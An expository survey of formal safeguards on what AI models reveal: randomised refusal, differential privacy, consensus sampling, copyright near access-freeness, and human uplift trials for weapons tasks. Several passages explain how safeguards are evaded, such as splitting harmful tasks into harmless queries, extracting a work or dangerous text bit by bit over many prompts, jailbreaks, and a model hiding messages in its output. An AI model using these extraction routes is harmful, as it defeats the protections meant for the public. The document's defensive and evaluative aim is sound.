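Glukhov and colleagues prove that if an empty reply is worth nothing, randomised refusal leaves other users with a fraction t of the model's original value, which is 1% in the example.

Their more general result applies to every mechanism whose single replies satisfy the definition. It concerns users who want to learn the answer to some question of their own. What such a user can expect to learn from a reply, in nats, is at most the sum of three amounts:

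- ε
- how uncertain the user's question would remain to someone who knew the answer to the dangerous question
- how much the reply reveals about *harmless* answers to the dangerous question

This limit applies to each dangerous question on the company's list and each prior in Φ, so the dangerous question closest to the user's question is likely to matter most.

Suppose a vaccine researcher asks the dangerous question with eight dangerous answers. Knowing the answer would remove all uncertainty about the researcher's question, and there are no harmless answers to learn about. The researcher can therefore expect to learn at most 0.02 of the 2 nats. Randomised refusal already provides that much, so no other mechanism could help this researcher more without breaking the limit.

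Unlike the researcher, the cook could get a full answer under the general result, because knowing the answer to the dangerous question wouldn't help anyone boil an egg. Randomised refusal can still turn the cook away, but that is a defect of the mechanism, and a better one might avoid it. The researcher's loss follows from the definition itself, which ignores what a user intends to do with a fact. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to honest users. This is right for dual-use information but need not be true of everything else.

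### An average compared with a limit on every output

Under randomised refusal, 99 out of 100 users learn nothing and one learns everything. The average is 0.02 nats per user, but no individual user learns that amount. Differential privacy with δ = 0 would not allow this, because it limits how much every output can reveal.

Approximate differential privacy would allow randomised refusal if δ were large enough. *Almost differential privacy*, a blog post by Desfontaines, describes a program that returns the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database with probability δ. This program satisfies the approximate definition with an ε of zero. Randomised refusal does much the same with dangerous answers, and its δ would be t, the probability of answering, or 1%. If a million people each asked the dangerous question once, about 10,000 would get the answer. A leaked medical record mainly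 harms the patient, but one reader with dangerous instructions could harm many people or publish the instructions for others.

Nuradha and Goldfeld prove how the two kinds of limit are related, using an average that counts all answers, not only dangerous ones. Pure differential privacy with an ε of 0.2 keeps this average at or below 0.02 nats. But limiting the average to 0.02 nats, even for every possible prior, guarantees differential privacy only with a δ of 0.2, which is far too large to be useful.

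If pure differential privacy limits every reply, and any of the eight answers might be the right one, then any reply the model could give in one case must also be possible in the other seven. A model that ever names an answer would therefore sometimes have to name a wrong one, like the employees who answered falsely because of their coin flips. With an ε of 0.2, it could name the right answer at most about 15% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. The survey company can correct for false answers because it has a thousand responses. A researcher with a single reply can't, and might prefer that the model not answer.

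Privacy training can also make models less accurate. Ramesh and Pruthi (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that models trained with differential privacy tended to state more falsehoods than models trained without it, and that stricter privacy made this worse. They trace the effect to the models spreading probability more evenly across possible outputs, which can make wrong statements more likely. The training protected the models' training data rather than limiting what their answers revealed, but the drawback is of the same kind.

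### How dangerous knowledge differs from a private record

Glukhov and colleagues hope to change AI safety as differential privacy changed privacy research. They compare filters on single replies to early anonymisation rules, and the attacks that split harmful tasks into harmless questions support the comparison. It is more doubtful that the same remedy can work, because differential privacy relies on several features of personal data that dangerous knowledge lacks.

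Differential privacy is designed to let general facts through, such as the link between smoking and cancer that raised Mary's premiums. How a poison acts on the body is also a general fact, and a model's knowledge of it doesn't depend on any single training document. Ramesh and Pruthi controlled how often facts appeared in the training data and found that frequent appearance can reduce the risk of false statements about them. Differentially private training could therefore obscure a detail from one patient's file while preserving a hazardous method that hundreds of papers describe. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns against using a privacy guarantee to justify releasing a model without further review, since the guarantee does not address whether the model's content is safe.

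A data set also has obvious neighbours, which differ from it in one record. It is hard to define a neighbour for a world that contains a dangerous fact, because nobody can make the fact false to see what the model would have said. A company could treat the 500 documents that describe a method as one group, but the guarantee weakens as the group grows. An ε of 0.1 for each document becomes 50 for all of them, which allows the adversary's odds to change by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Even if the company removed all 500, a good model might work out the method from ordinary textbooks.

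Bai and colleagues point out that if one patient could have infected everyone else, completely hiding that patient's illness would mean comparing the data with an empty database, and any release that passed this test would be useless. Choosing a smaller unit doesn't help much either. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that language has no "universal unit for sensitive information" and that deleting individual words rarely stops a reader from inferring the rest from context.

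Differential privacy's guarantee also holds whatever the adversary believes, whereas information censorship covers only the priors in Φ and the questions on the company's list. If the company put every possible prior in Φ to be safe, it would include an adversary who has heard a remark like the one about Terry Gross, for example that the dangerous method is A if an egg takes less than five minutes to boil and B if it takes longer. A reply about boiling eggs would leak the dangerous answer to that adversary, so the company would have to withhold it too. Dwork avoided this problem by limiting only what one record adds. Without a similar baseline, a company has to leave some adversaries out of Φ and hope that they don't exist. The list of questions also creates a security risk, because the company has to write down the dangerous answers to measure leakage, and someone could steal the file.

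Finally, someone has to track the total amount of information released. A hospital can do this for the statistics it publishes because it controls access to its records, but knowledge of chemistry is in many companies' models and in libraries. An adversary who uses ten companies' models, or ten unlinked accounts at one company, gets ten separate allowances, which no one adds together.

### Comparing the model with one that never learned the facts

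A company could get something like a neighbouring data set by removing the hazardous documents and training a second model on the rest. The guarantee would then be that users learn little from the full model that they could not have learned from the filtered one. The company would have to list hazardous documents instead of beliefs and questions, and the filtered model would serve as the missing counterfactual baseline.

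*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends a method from copyright research into an algorithm that could enforce such a guarantee. With two models, the algorithm picks one at random, draws a reply from it, and calculates how likely each model was to write that reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the smaller likelihood divided by the average of the two. If both models were equally likely to write the reply, the algorithm always accepts it. If the full model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing it and the filtered model a one-in-a-million chance, the algorithm accepts it only 0.2% of the time. After R rejections, the algorithm returns nothing.

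Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe reply is then at most R times the chance for the safer model. If R is 10 and the filtered model would describe a dangerous method once in a million replies, the combined system would describe it at most ten times in a million. The proof works for any set of unsafe texts, so the company doesn't have to specify in advance which texts are unsafe or what any adversary believes.

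They designed the algorithm mainly for hidden flaws, such as a message that one untrustworthy model conceals in its output. They expect it to be less useful against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models. It may work better when one model lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether, since no jailbreak can extract a fact that the model never learned and can't work out.

The guarantee applies to one request at a time, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that leakage can accumulate over repeated requests. If the filtered model can produce all the harmless pieces of a dangerous answer, both models will supply them and the algorithm will let them through. A company might accept this because the hazardous documents made no difference, but the adversary still gets the answer.

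The algorithm can also frustrate users by returning nothing. The chance of this is (1 − Z)^R, where Z measures how much the models' likely replies overlap and R is the number of rounds. With an overlap of 0.1 and ten rounds, it returns nothing 35% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even safe language models may overlap very little, because small differences in training lead them to word things differently. And if the two models overlap mainly on harmless subjects, a user who gets no reply can guess that the filtered model didn't know about the subject.

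### Limiting access and narrowing the questions

Limiting how many requests each person can make gives k a definite value. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, calculate how many requests an attacker needs. Suppose a secret has K equally likely values and each reply leaks at most I bits about it. An attacker who is willing to fail a fraction f of the time then needs at least

((1 − f) log₂ K − 1) / I

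requests. When the attackers in their experiments could see only the text of the replies, they needed about a thousand. They needed far fewer when they could also see the model's reasoning, so a company can make attacks slower by hiding it.

A cap on requests protects the company only if no adversary has more than one allowance. Besides better ways of linking accounts, Sun and colleagues suggest controlling what people can do with the answers. For example, a company might run a program on its own computers without handing over the code. It could also give vetted researchers fuller answers than it gives strangers. Information censorship doesn't allow more access for users with good intentions, but a company can set different limits for different people and use checks and contracts to decide who gets which.

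Narrower definitions of what is dangerous would also allow honest users to learn more. Suppose a researcher's question has sixteen equally likely answers, so there are 2.8 nats to learn. If knowing the answer to the dangerous question would narrow the sixteen down to two, then under the general result the researcher can learn at most 0.02 + ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, assuming that all the answers to the dangerous question are dangerous. If the company rewrites the dangerous question so that knowing its answer would still leave four possibilities, the limit rises to about 1.4 nats, half of what the researcher wanted to know.

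To provide those 1.4 nats, the model would have to help the researcher choose among the last four possibilities without revealing which four they are. The company must also be right that this finer detail is harmless. An adversary who has already used a textbook to narrow the sixteen answers to four could use the same reply to find the correct one. The leakage score would still be zero, because the rewritten question no longer covers that detail.

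## Copyright: a formal definition that failed and was revised

Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling, which checks a model's replies against a safer model, builds on a method for preventing copyright infringement. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to let companies train models on copyrighted works and still guarantee that the models would almost never reproduce one.

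In American law, an author who alleges copying has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to its original elements. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied, and each owns a copyright. The law protects an author's expression, not the ideas behind it. Anyone may cook the dishes in a cookbook, but not reprint its text and photographs.

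### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues turned the idea of access into a counterfactual baseline. For each protected work C, they compare the real model with a "safe" model trained without C. The real model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt x, every protected work C and every possible output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

The left side is the probability that the real model answers x with y, and safe_C gives the corresponding probability for the safe model. Adding up the inequality over all outputs that resemble C shows that the real model's chance of copying C is at most the safe model's chance multiplied by the same factor. If k is 10, the factor is 1,024. Suppose the safe model has a one in 10^12 chance of writing something substantially similar to a particular poem. The real model's chance is then at most 1,024 in 10^12, or about one in a billion.

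The inequality resembles the one in differential privacy, but it only sets an upper limit on probabilities, and it applies to the model's outputs instead of the model. A model could store every book it was trained on and still satisfy the definition, as long as it didn't reproduce them in its outputs. Vyas and colleagues accept this because they want to prevent infringing outputs, not to keep the training data secret. They also think a larger leak is acceptable for copyright than for privacy, because a few bits can reveal a diagnosis but are too few to make up a protected work.

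If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to print it, the definition allows the model to do so, because the safe model would print it too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a poem into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copy.

They also consider a weaker version, which limits only the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With an average limit of 10 bits, a model could recite the poem about 27% of the time, even if the safe model's chance of doing so were one in 10^12. They get a useful guarantee from this version only by assuming that the logarithm is rarely far from its average.

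Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves and train a model on each. If every work appears in only one item of the data, at least one of the two models has never seen it. They then combine the models, q₁ and q₂, by giving each output the smaller of its two probabilities:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z

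Dividing by Z, the sum of all the smaller probabilities, makes the results add up to 1. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of reciting a poem that only it has memorised, and the two otherwise behave identically. The smaller probability is zero for each poem, so the combined model never recites either. Z is one half, so every other output becomes twice as likely, and k is 1. In general, k is at most log₂(1/Z), which is small when the two models give similar probabilities to most outputs.

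Vyas and colleagues tested a variant on small images. They added many copies of two pictures to the training data, then rejected any output that was more than 2^500 times as likely under the full model as under one of the safe models. This removed 3.5% of the full model's images, and none of 2,000 images from the resulting model copied either picture. The limit on the probability of an exact copy may be tiny even with a factor of 2^500, because Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would reproduce a given picture exactly with a probability of only about 2^−7680. This estimate doesn't cover near copies.

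### How a model can meet the definition and still copy

Cohen, who also devised the downcoding attack on k-anonymity, proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026) that this definition does not prevent verbatim copying. The paper gives two constructions.

One of them defeats the method of combining two models. Suppose a training program stores each book with a description of its ideas. The trained model outputs the book when a prompt matches the description, and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. Suppose also that one book appears only in the first half of the data, and no other book has the same description. Given that description, the first model outputs the book with probability 1 and anything else with probability 0. The second model was not trained on the book and has only a tiny chance of producing it. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore zero for everything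 except the book. Dividing by Z raises the book's probability to 1, so the combined model outputs it every time.

A user doesn't need to supply any of the author's wording to get a model to reproduce a work. In Cohen's example, a model could recite Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* when asked for rhyming advice about making one's way in life and coping with fear and loneliness.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their method guarantees a different k for each prompt. If the second model has a one in 10^12 chance of writing the book, Z is 10^−12 and k is about 40. The limit on the probability of copying is then 2^40 × 10^−12, or about 1, so it rules nothing out. The method protects works only if the two models are likely to give some of the same answers to the prompt, which is unlikely when only one half of the data contains an answer.

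A model that kept k at 10 for every prompt could not reproduce the book this way, but Cohen's other construction allows copying even when k is fixed. The safe model answers every prompt with ten random bits, so it copies nothing. The real model answers the prompt "1" with the first ten bits of its training data, "2" with the next ten, and so on. The safe model would produce any given ten bits with a probability of 1/1,024. The real model produces them with certainty, which is 2^10 times as likely, so the real model satisfies the definition with k = 10. A 1,000-character poem is about 8,000 bits, so a user can extract it with about 800 prompts.

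A smaller k only makes this slower. With k at 0.1, the model can give the correct bit about 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. A user who asks for the same bit 5,000 times and takes the more common answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Recovering the whole poem this way would take 40 million prompts.

This construction works because the definition covers one reply at a time. The allowances add up, so after 800 prompts the permitted factor is 2^8000, which cancels the 2^−8000 chance that random bits would spell the poem. Differentially private training does not have this weakness, because all of a user's prompts count as later processing of the trained model.

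Cohen calls a training method *tainted* if one fixed procedure can extract works from any data set. Given the trained model and the ideas of one work in the data, the procedure must output something substantially similar to a work in the data more than 99% of the time. Someone who follows the procedure isn't to blame for the copying, because it was fixed before anyone chose the data. Both of Cohen's constructions are tainted, and Cohen argues that any worthwhile definition of copyright protection must exclude tainted methods.

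Nobody would build a model like either of these on purpose, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. But Cohen also discusses an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image models that had trained repeatedly on particular pictures. The protected model copied a picture in 0.4% of attempts when the prompt was the picture's original caption, and in 8.5% when an algorithm had optimised the prompt. When an attacker made many attempts and kept the closest match, the rates rose to 13.6% with original captions and 77.4% with optimised prompts. The experiment used a modified version of Vyas and colleagues' method, so their theorem does not directly apply, but Cohen considers the results strong evidence of a weakness.

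Researchers still use the definition. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a powerful model with a small one trained only on openly licensed or public-domain text. At each step, the method limits how far the probabilities for the next word can move from the small model's, and it saves any unused allowance for later steps. If the prompt resembles memorised text, such as the opening of a famous novel, the method starts with a smaller allowance. In tests on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, it removed up to 75% of the difference in measured copying between the two models.

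That is good evidence that the method reduces ordinary copying. But the formal guarantee covers only the reply to a single prompt, and its main version limits only the average, so it has both weaknesses described above.

### Blameless users and clean rooms

Cohen observes that no model can stop a user who is determined to copy, since a user who already has a poem can type it out without any help. Cohen's replacement definition is therefore meant to protect people who use a model carefully from copying by accident.

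The definition borrows from *clean-room design*, which companies use to build products compatible with a competitor's. A team receives a description of what the competitor's product does but never sees the product itself. Any similarity between the two products must then be a coincidence or follow from the description.

In Cohen's version, the clean room is an imaginary world in which the same user works with a model trained after the company removed a protected work, and everything derived from it, from the training data. The user may send any number of prompts, edit the replies and draw on other sources before producing a final work. Cohen calls the user *β-blameless* if, for every protected work the company might remove, the user's chance of producing something substantially similar to it in the clean room is at most β. The same limit covers protected works that were never in the data.

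The user must meet this condition whatever auxiliary information they have. For example, a children's author who owns *Green Eggs and Ham* must still be able to write a story that doesn't copy it.

A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user copies any protected work in the real world with probability at most κ, where β measures how careful the user is. Because the definition covers everything the user does with the model, an attacker can't get around it by spreading a work over 800 prompts. Cohen proves that the definition excludes tainted methods, provided that authors can express the same ideas in enough different ways.

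Cohen then proves that differential privacy is enough to satisfy the definition if the training data are *golden*, which means that for each protected work, at most one item in the data derives from it. A golden data set could contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright.

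If the data are golden, removing a work and everything derived from it removes at most one item. Differential privacy therefore limits how much more likely the user is to copy that work in the real world than in the clean room, where the chance is at most β. Cohen adds up these limits for all N protected works from which items in the data derive, and adds another β for works that were never in the data. The result is

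κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

The table shows the resulting limits on the user's risk when δ is zero. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about one in a million or one in a billion.

| Protected works in the data | ε | Limit on the risk if β is one in a million | Limit on the risk if β is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 5.4% | 0.005% |
| 20,000 | 5 | no limit | 0.3% |
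| 200,000 | 1 | 54% | 0.05% |
| 200,000 | 5 | no limit | 3% |

Cohen imagines someone writing a wedding toast, who would accept a 10% risk, and the novelist Stephen King, who would accept a risk of only one in a billion. With 200,000 works and an ε of 5, Cohen estimates that they would need β values of about 10^−6 and 10^−15, respectively. Both estimates are too high, because the formula gives about 3 × 10^−9 for the toast and 3 × 10^−17 for the novel. Even the person writing the toast would have to be nearly as careful as Cohen thinks possible.

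The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it counts every work in the data as a possible target. Someone generating a realistic picture of a bird will not copy the Cat in the Hat by accident. Cohen expects that counting only works with similar ideas would lower the limit considerably, but has not proved a lower limit.

Golden data are hard to obtain. Cohen thinks experts could check tens of thousands of items, at considerable expense, but calls it hopeless to check all the data needed to train a large model from scratch. The method is more realistic for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, but the guarantee would then cover only the new data. If the original model had already memorised a novel, a careful user might copy it even in the clean room, and so would not count as blameless.

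Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid copying works they know, except that they seem to do so every day. The mathematics shows only that differentially private training on golden data adds little to whatever risk of copying the user already has.

### Objections from copyright law

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that definitions of this kind are both too strict and too lenient. They are too strict because they limit every kind of influence a work can have, while the law permits and even encourages some kinds. Authors may take facts and ideas from a protected book, and may sometimes use its expression. The rap group 2 Live Crew borrowed heavily from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the United States Supreme Court ruled that their parody could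 be fair use.

A company might try to allow for parody by choosing a safe model that has learned to parody Orbison's song. Elkin-Koren and colleagues explain that this fails because the real model has to stay close to the safe models for all protected works, including, say, the one for an unrelated novel. If that safe model wasn't trained on the song, it is very unlikely to write the parody, so the real model can't write it often either. Every safe model would have to be trained on the song before the real model could parody it.

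The definitions are too lenient when other items in the training data contain a work's expression. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith allowed Andy Warhol to base one illustration on her portrait of the singer Prince, but he made sixteen. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could reproduce what is original in Goldsmith's photograph, so removing only the photograph from the training data would not make the model safe. Cohen adds that even fully licensed data might not be safe, because a licensed adaptation can still contain expression from the original.

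Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, and says that neither Vyas and colleagues nor Cohen proposed one. They want a condition that is sufficient to prevent copying. A condition that is too strict can still prevent it, even if it also rules out some lawful outputs, but one that is too lenient can't. Cohen therefore accepts the excessive strictness and addresses the leniency with the golden data requirement, which allows the data to include the photograph or one of Warhol's pictures, but not several of these works.

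That answer is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but it doesn't address Elkin-Koren and colleagues' concern about the wider effects. If companies generally adopted the stricter condition, their users would lose parodies and quotations that the law deliberately protects.

In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) object that near access-freeness rests on a misunderstanding of the role of access. A defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. Cohen concedes this point. If a model's output closely resembles a book it trained on, the model had access to the book, regardless of what a different model would have written. Near access-freeness can therefore help a company only by making such outputs rare.

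Lee and colleagues also doubt that companies can remove every copy of a work and everything similar to it. They mention text collections in which some passages still appeared more than 60,000 times, even though the creators claimed to have removed duplicates.

The law may also hold blameless users responsible. George Harrison was held liable for "My Sweet Lord" because a court found that he had subconsciously copied an older song. Lee and colleagues think the same rule makes sense for someone who runs their own model and unknowingly generates a protected character. When a company provides the model, they think responsibility could depend on the request. A user who asks for the heroines of *Frozen* by name has chosen to copy them, but if the user asks only for "heroic princesses" and gets the same characters, the company arguably did the copying.

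Cohen accepts that blameless users may be liable under current law but considers this unjust, since users often can't tell whether an output infringes. Cohen proposes that the company pay if the copied work appears too often in its training data. Experts could settle that by examining the data, without reconstructing what the user did or intended.

Courts have not agreed on what counts as copying by a model. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) reports that a German court treated a model as a copy of the works it had memorised. Haviv and colleagues disagree with that view, partly because people who extract a text from a model often supply much of it themselves. In one study, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* with prompts taken from the book. Haviv and colleagues recommend judging outputs by the standards of copyright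 law, which would again make much of the question depend on inspecting the text.

### When the user is the adversary

Vyas and colleagues' definition applies to a process and compares it with a counterfactual baseline, as a semantic definition should, but a user can still extract whole works by combining permitted replies. The same could happen with dangerous knowledge. With ten rounds, consensus sampling gives a near access-free guarantee with k at about 3.3 (log₂ 10). By Cohen's argument, a system could satisfy this guarantee and still release three bits of a dangerous document with each reply. A user could then extract a 3,000-character page with about 8,000 prompts. The guarantee does not rule out such a leak, though this doesn't show that consensus sampling would leak in this way.

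Cohen's definition solves the problem of repeated prompts, but its guarantee covers only blameless users, meaning those who would not copy a work even with it in front of them. Someone who wants to build a weapon will use dangerous instructions wherever they find them, so the guarantee does not cover them. That is acceptable for copyright, where a user who sets out to copy a novel can take the blame, but a company that wants to prevent an attack needs a guarantee that covers the attacker.

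In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues offer a definition that does cover adversaries. It considers someone who has prior knowledge of a protected work and access to the model, and who tries to reconstruct the work. With differentially private training, their chance of success is at most e^ε times the best chance of guessing the work from prior knowledge alone, plus δ. If that best chance is one in 10^12, ε is 5 and δ is zero, the limit is about 1.5 in 10^10. An outsider can also test the claim, and would disprove it by reconstructing works more often than the limit allows. Saha and colleagues point out that neither near access-freeness nor Cohen's definition can be audited this way.

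This guarantee depends on knowing how many items in the training data share the work's expression, and it weakens as that number grows. It also protects only expression. A model that explained a dangerous method in its own words could satisfy all of these definitions. Copyright law leaves ideas free to use, and Cohen's clean room allows the user to start with a description of them, which may be all that someone trying to build a weapon needs.

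## Measuring what a person can do with a model's help

When developers of the most capable models assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they usually ask how much more a person could do with it than without it. This is a semantic question, because the answer depends on the person and the other help available as well as on the model's text. These developers do not promise a numerical limit on what an adversary can learn.

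Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this difference *harmful capability uplift*. Their counterfactual baseline is what a determined user could do with search engines, public documents and ordinary software. They express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance with conventional tools alone

If 6% of novices complete a task with conventional tools and 12% complete it when they also have the model, U is 2. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone does with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. Measuring U takes experiments with people, whereas Glukhov and colleagues' leakage score and Brown and colleagues' uplift test used small language models as adversaries.

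Few such experiments exist. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, five of them by Anthropic. Four do not state how many people took part, four report no ratio, and only one, by OpenAI, was published with its data. The results are also hard to compare. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic found that people who used the model to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons did 2.1 times as well as people without it, a statistically significant difference. In its later report on Claude 4, the company reported a ratio of 1.5 for the same model on a task with the same description, and the difference was not significant.

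### Thresholds and their baselines

Several developers have made uplift part of their rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have also been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that reached its "High" threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, quotes the threshold for biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. Reflection AI rates models by their effect on the balance between attack and defence. Its first model, Beam, released in November 2026, is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run it. The *Beam Model Technical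 Report* (2026) rates Beam "Limited", the rating for a model that makes no material difference.

| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | Not stated |
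| Anthropic, new weapons | Let a well-resourced team do without a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Reflection AI, above "Limited" | Materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the threats | Comparable open-weight models |

None of these thresholds specifies how much help is too much. The commentary on OpenAI's framework objects that enabling novices could mean enabling 0.01% of them or all of them.

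The choice of baseline matters at least as much. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam answered 61% of questions correctly, while the median expert scored below 31% on questions from their own field. Beam had the highest score of the 13 open-weight models Reflection AI compared, but the next best scored 60.7%. Someone with only the tools of 2021 might gain a lot from a model like this, but someone who already had the next-best model would gain almost nothing, at least in the knowledge this test covers.

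### Trials with novices

Four studies published in 2026 measured uplift with three kinds of task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on practical laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested them on biology problems solved on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used a planning exercise, in which people with a little scientific training wrote attack plans and experts graded them. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Reflection AI also used a planning exercise as part of its assessment of Beam.

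| Study | People | Comparison group's tools | Time allowed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Internet without language models | 39 four-hour sessions | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Internet without language models | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Accuracy 4.16 times as high with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Search engine | One or two days | Material uplift in one of four domains |
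| Reflection AI | 20 | Another open-weight model, Kimi K3 | Five hours | Average score 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and five tasks that together modelled a standard virology workflow, but no instructions for carrying them out. A random half could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial cannot rule out that the models made success much less likely or that they more than doubled its likelihood.

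Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore looked for smaller signs of progress. People with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. However, the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no benefit, and they designed the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Hong and colleagues conclude that models of that period gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially increase their completion of complex laboratory work.

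Participants in the computer-based study used some of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and gained much more. Zhang and colleagues report that participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts with only the internet.

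This study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 of the participants to work with or without models, but the other ten alternated between the two, and a few people found some of the questions online. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both experiments, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That fits Hong and colleagues' finding that both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and scoring, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of physical work.

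### Expert-level answers without uplift

Gupta and colleagues distinguish between helping someone write a plan from scratch and helping them improve one they already have. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Two other groups planned for a single day, one with the model and one without. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

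The researchers defined material uplift before looking at the scores. The model had to raise the average on at least one measure, such as accuracy or the estimated chance of success, by at least a tenth of the scale. The increase also had to be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of measures tested. Both conditions had to hold for new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the updated model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

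The same experts judged the model's instruction equal to an expert's or better in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, although neither domain showed material uplift. Good instruction adds little if people can do about as well with a search engine, or if they cannot put the instruction to use. An inspector who graded only the model's answers, without a comparison group, could therefore have concluded without enough evidence that the model was dangerous in all four domains.

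However, Gupta and colleagues' standard makes it easy to miss an effect. In the chemical domain, the model's help with the operational side of existing plans fell just short of the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should use a more lenient standard, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They warn against relying only on strict statistical corrections like those Gupta and colleagues used, and recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter.

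Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. A company should instead choose in advance the largest effect it could accept, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. They mention a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect. By that standard, the laboratory trial was reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because the upper limit of its confidence interval was 2.62. For a company that could accept only a doubling, the trial was too small to rule out a larger effect.

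### One participant out of ten

In Reflection AI's trial, people without scientific backgrounds planned a hypothetical laboratory project with either Beam or Kimi K3. Of the ten who used Kimi K3, eight scored zero and one scored 56. The other must have scored about 10, since the reported average was 6.6. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero.

Dividing 6.6 by 0.4 suggests that Kimi K3 users did about 16 times as well as Beam users. Without the person who scored 56, this ratio would be less than 3. With samples this small, one unusually able or persistent person can determine the result, and an infinite U may only mean that nobody in a small comparison group succeeded by luck.

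Reflection AI acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, and treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. But it concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group without a model. Without a model, the person who scored 56 might have done as well using a search engine, or might have scored zero. An uplift study is supposed to detect the second case, and a median score of zero does not rule it out.

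### Why a measurement is not a guarantee

Suppose a company tests a model on 100 novices and none of them completes a dangerous task. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail about 5% of the time. (Nazeri and colleagues' formula gives 3.6% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error in this direction.) With ten novices, the limit is 26%. To rule out a success rate of 0.01%, the lower of the two figures in the commentary on OpenAI's threshold, a company would need about 30,000 participants and no successes.

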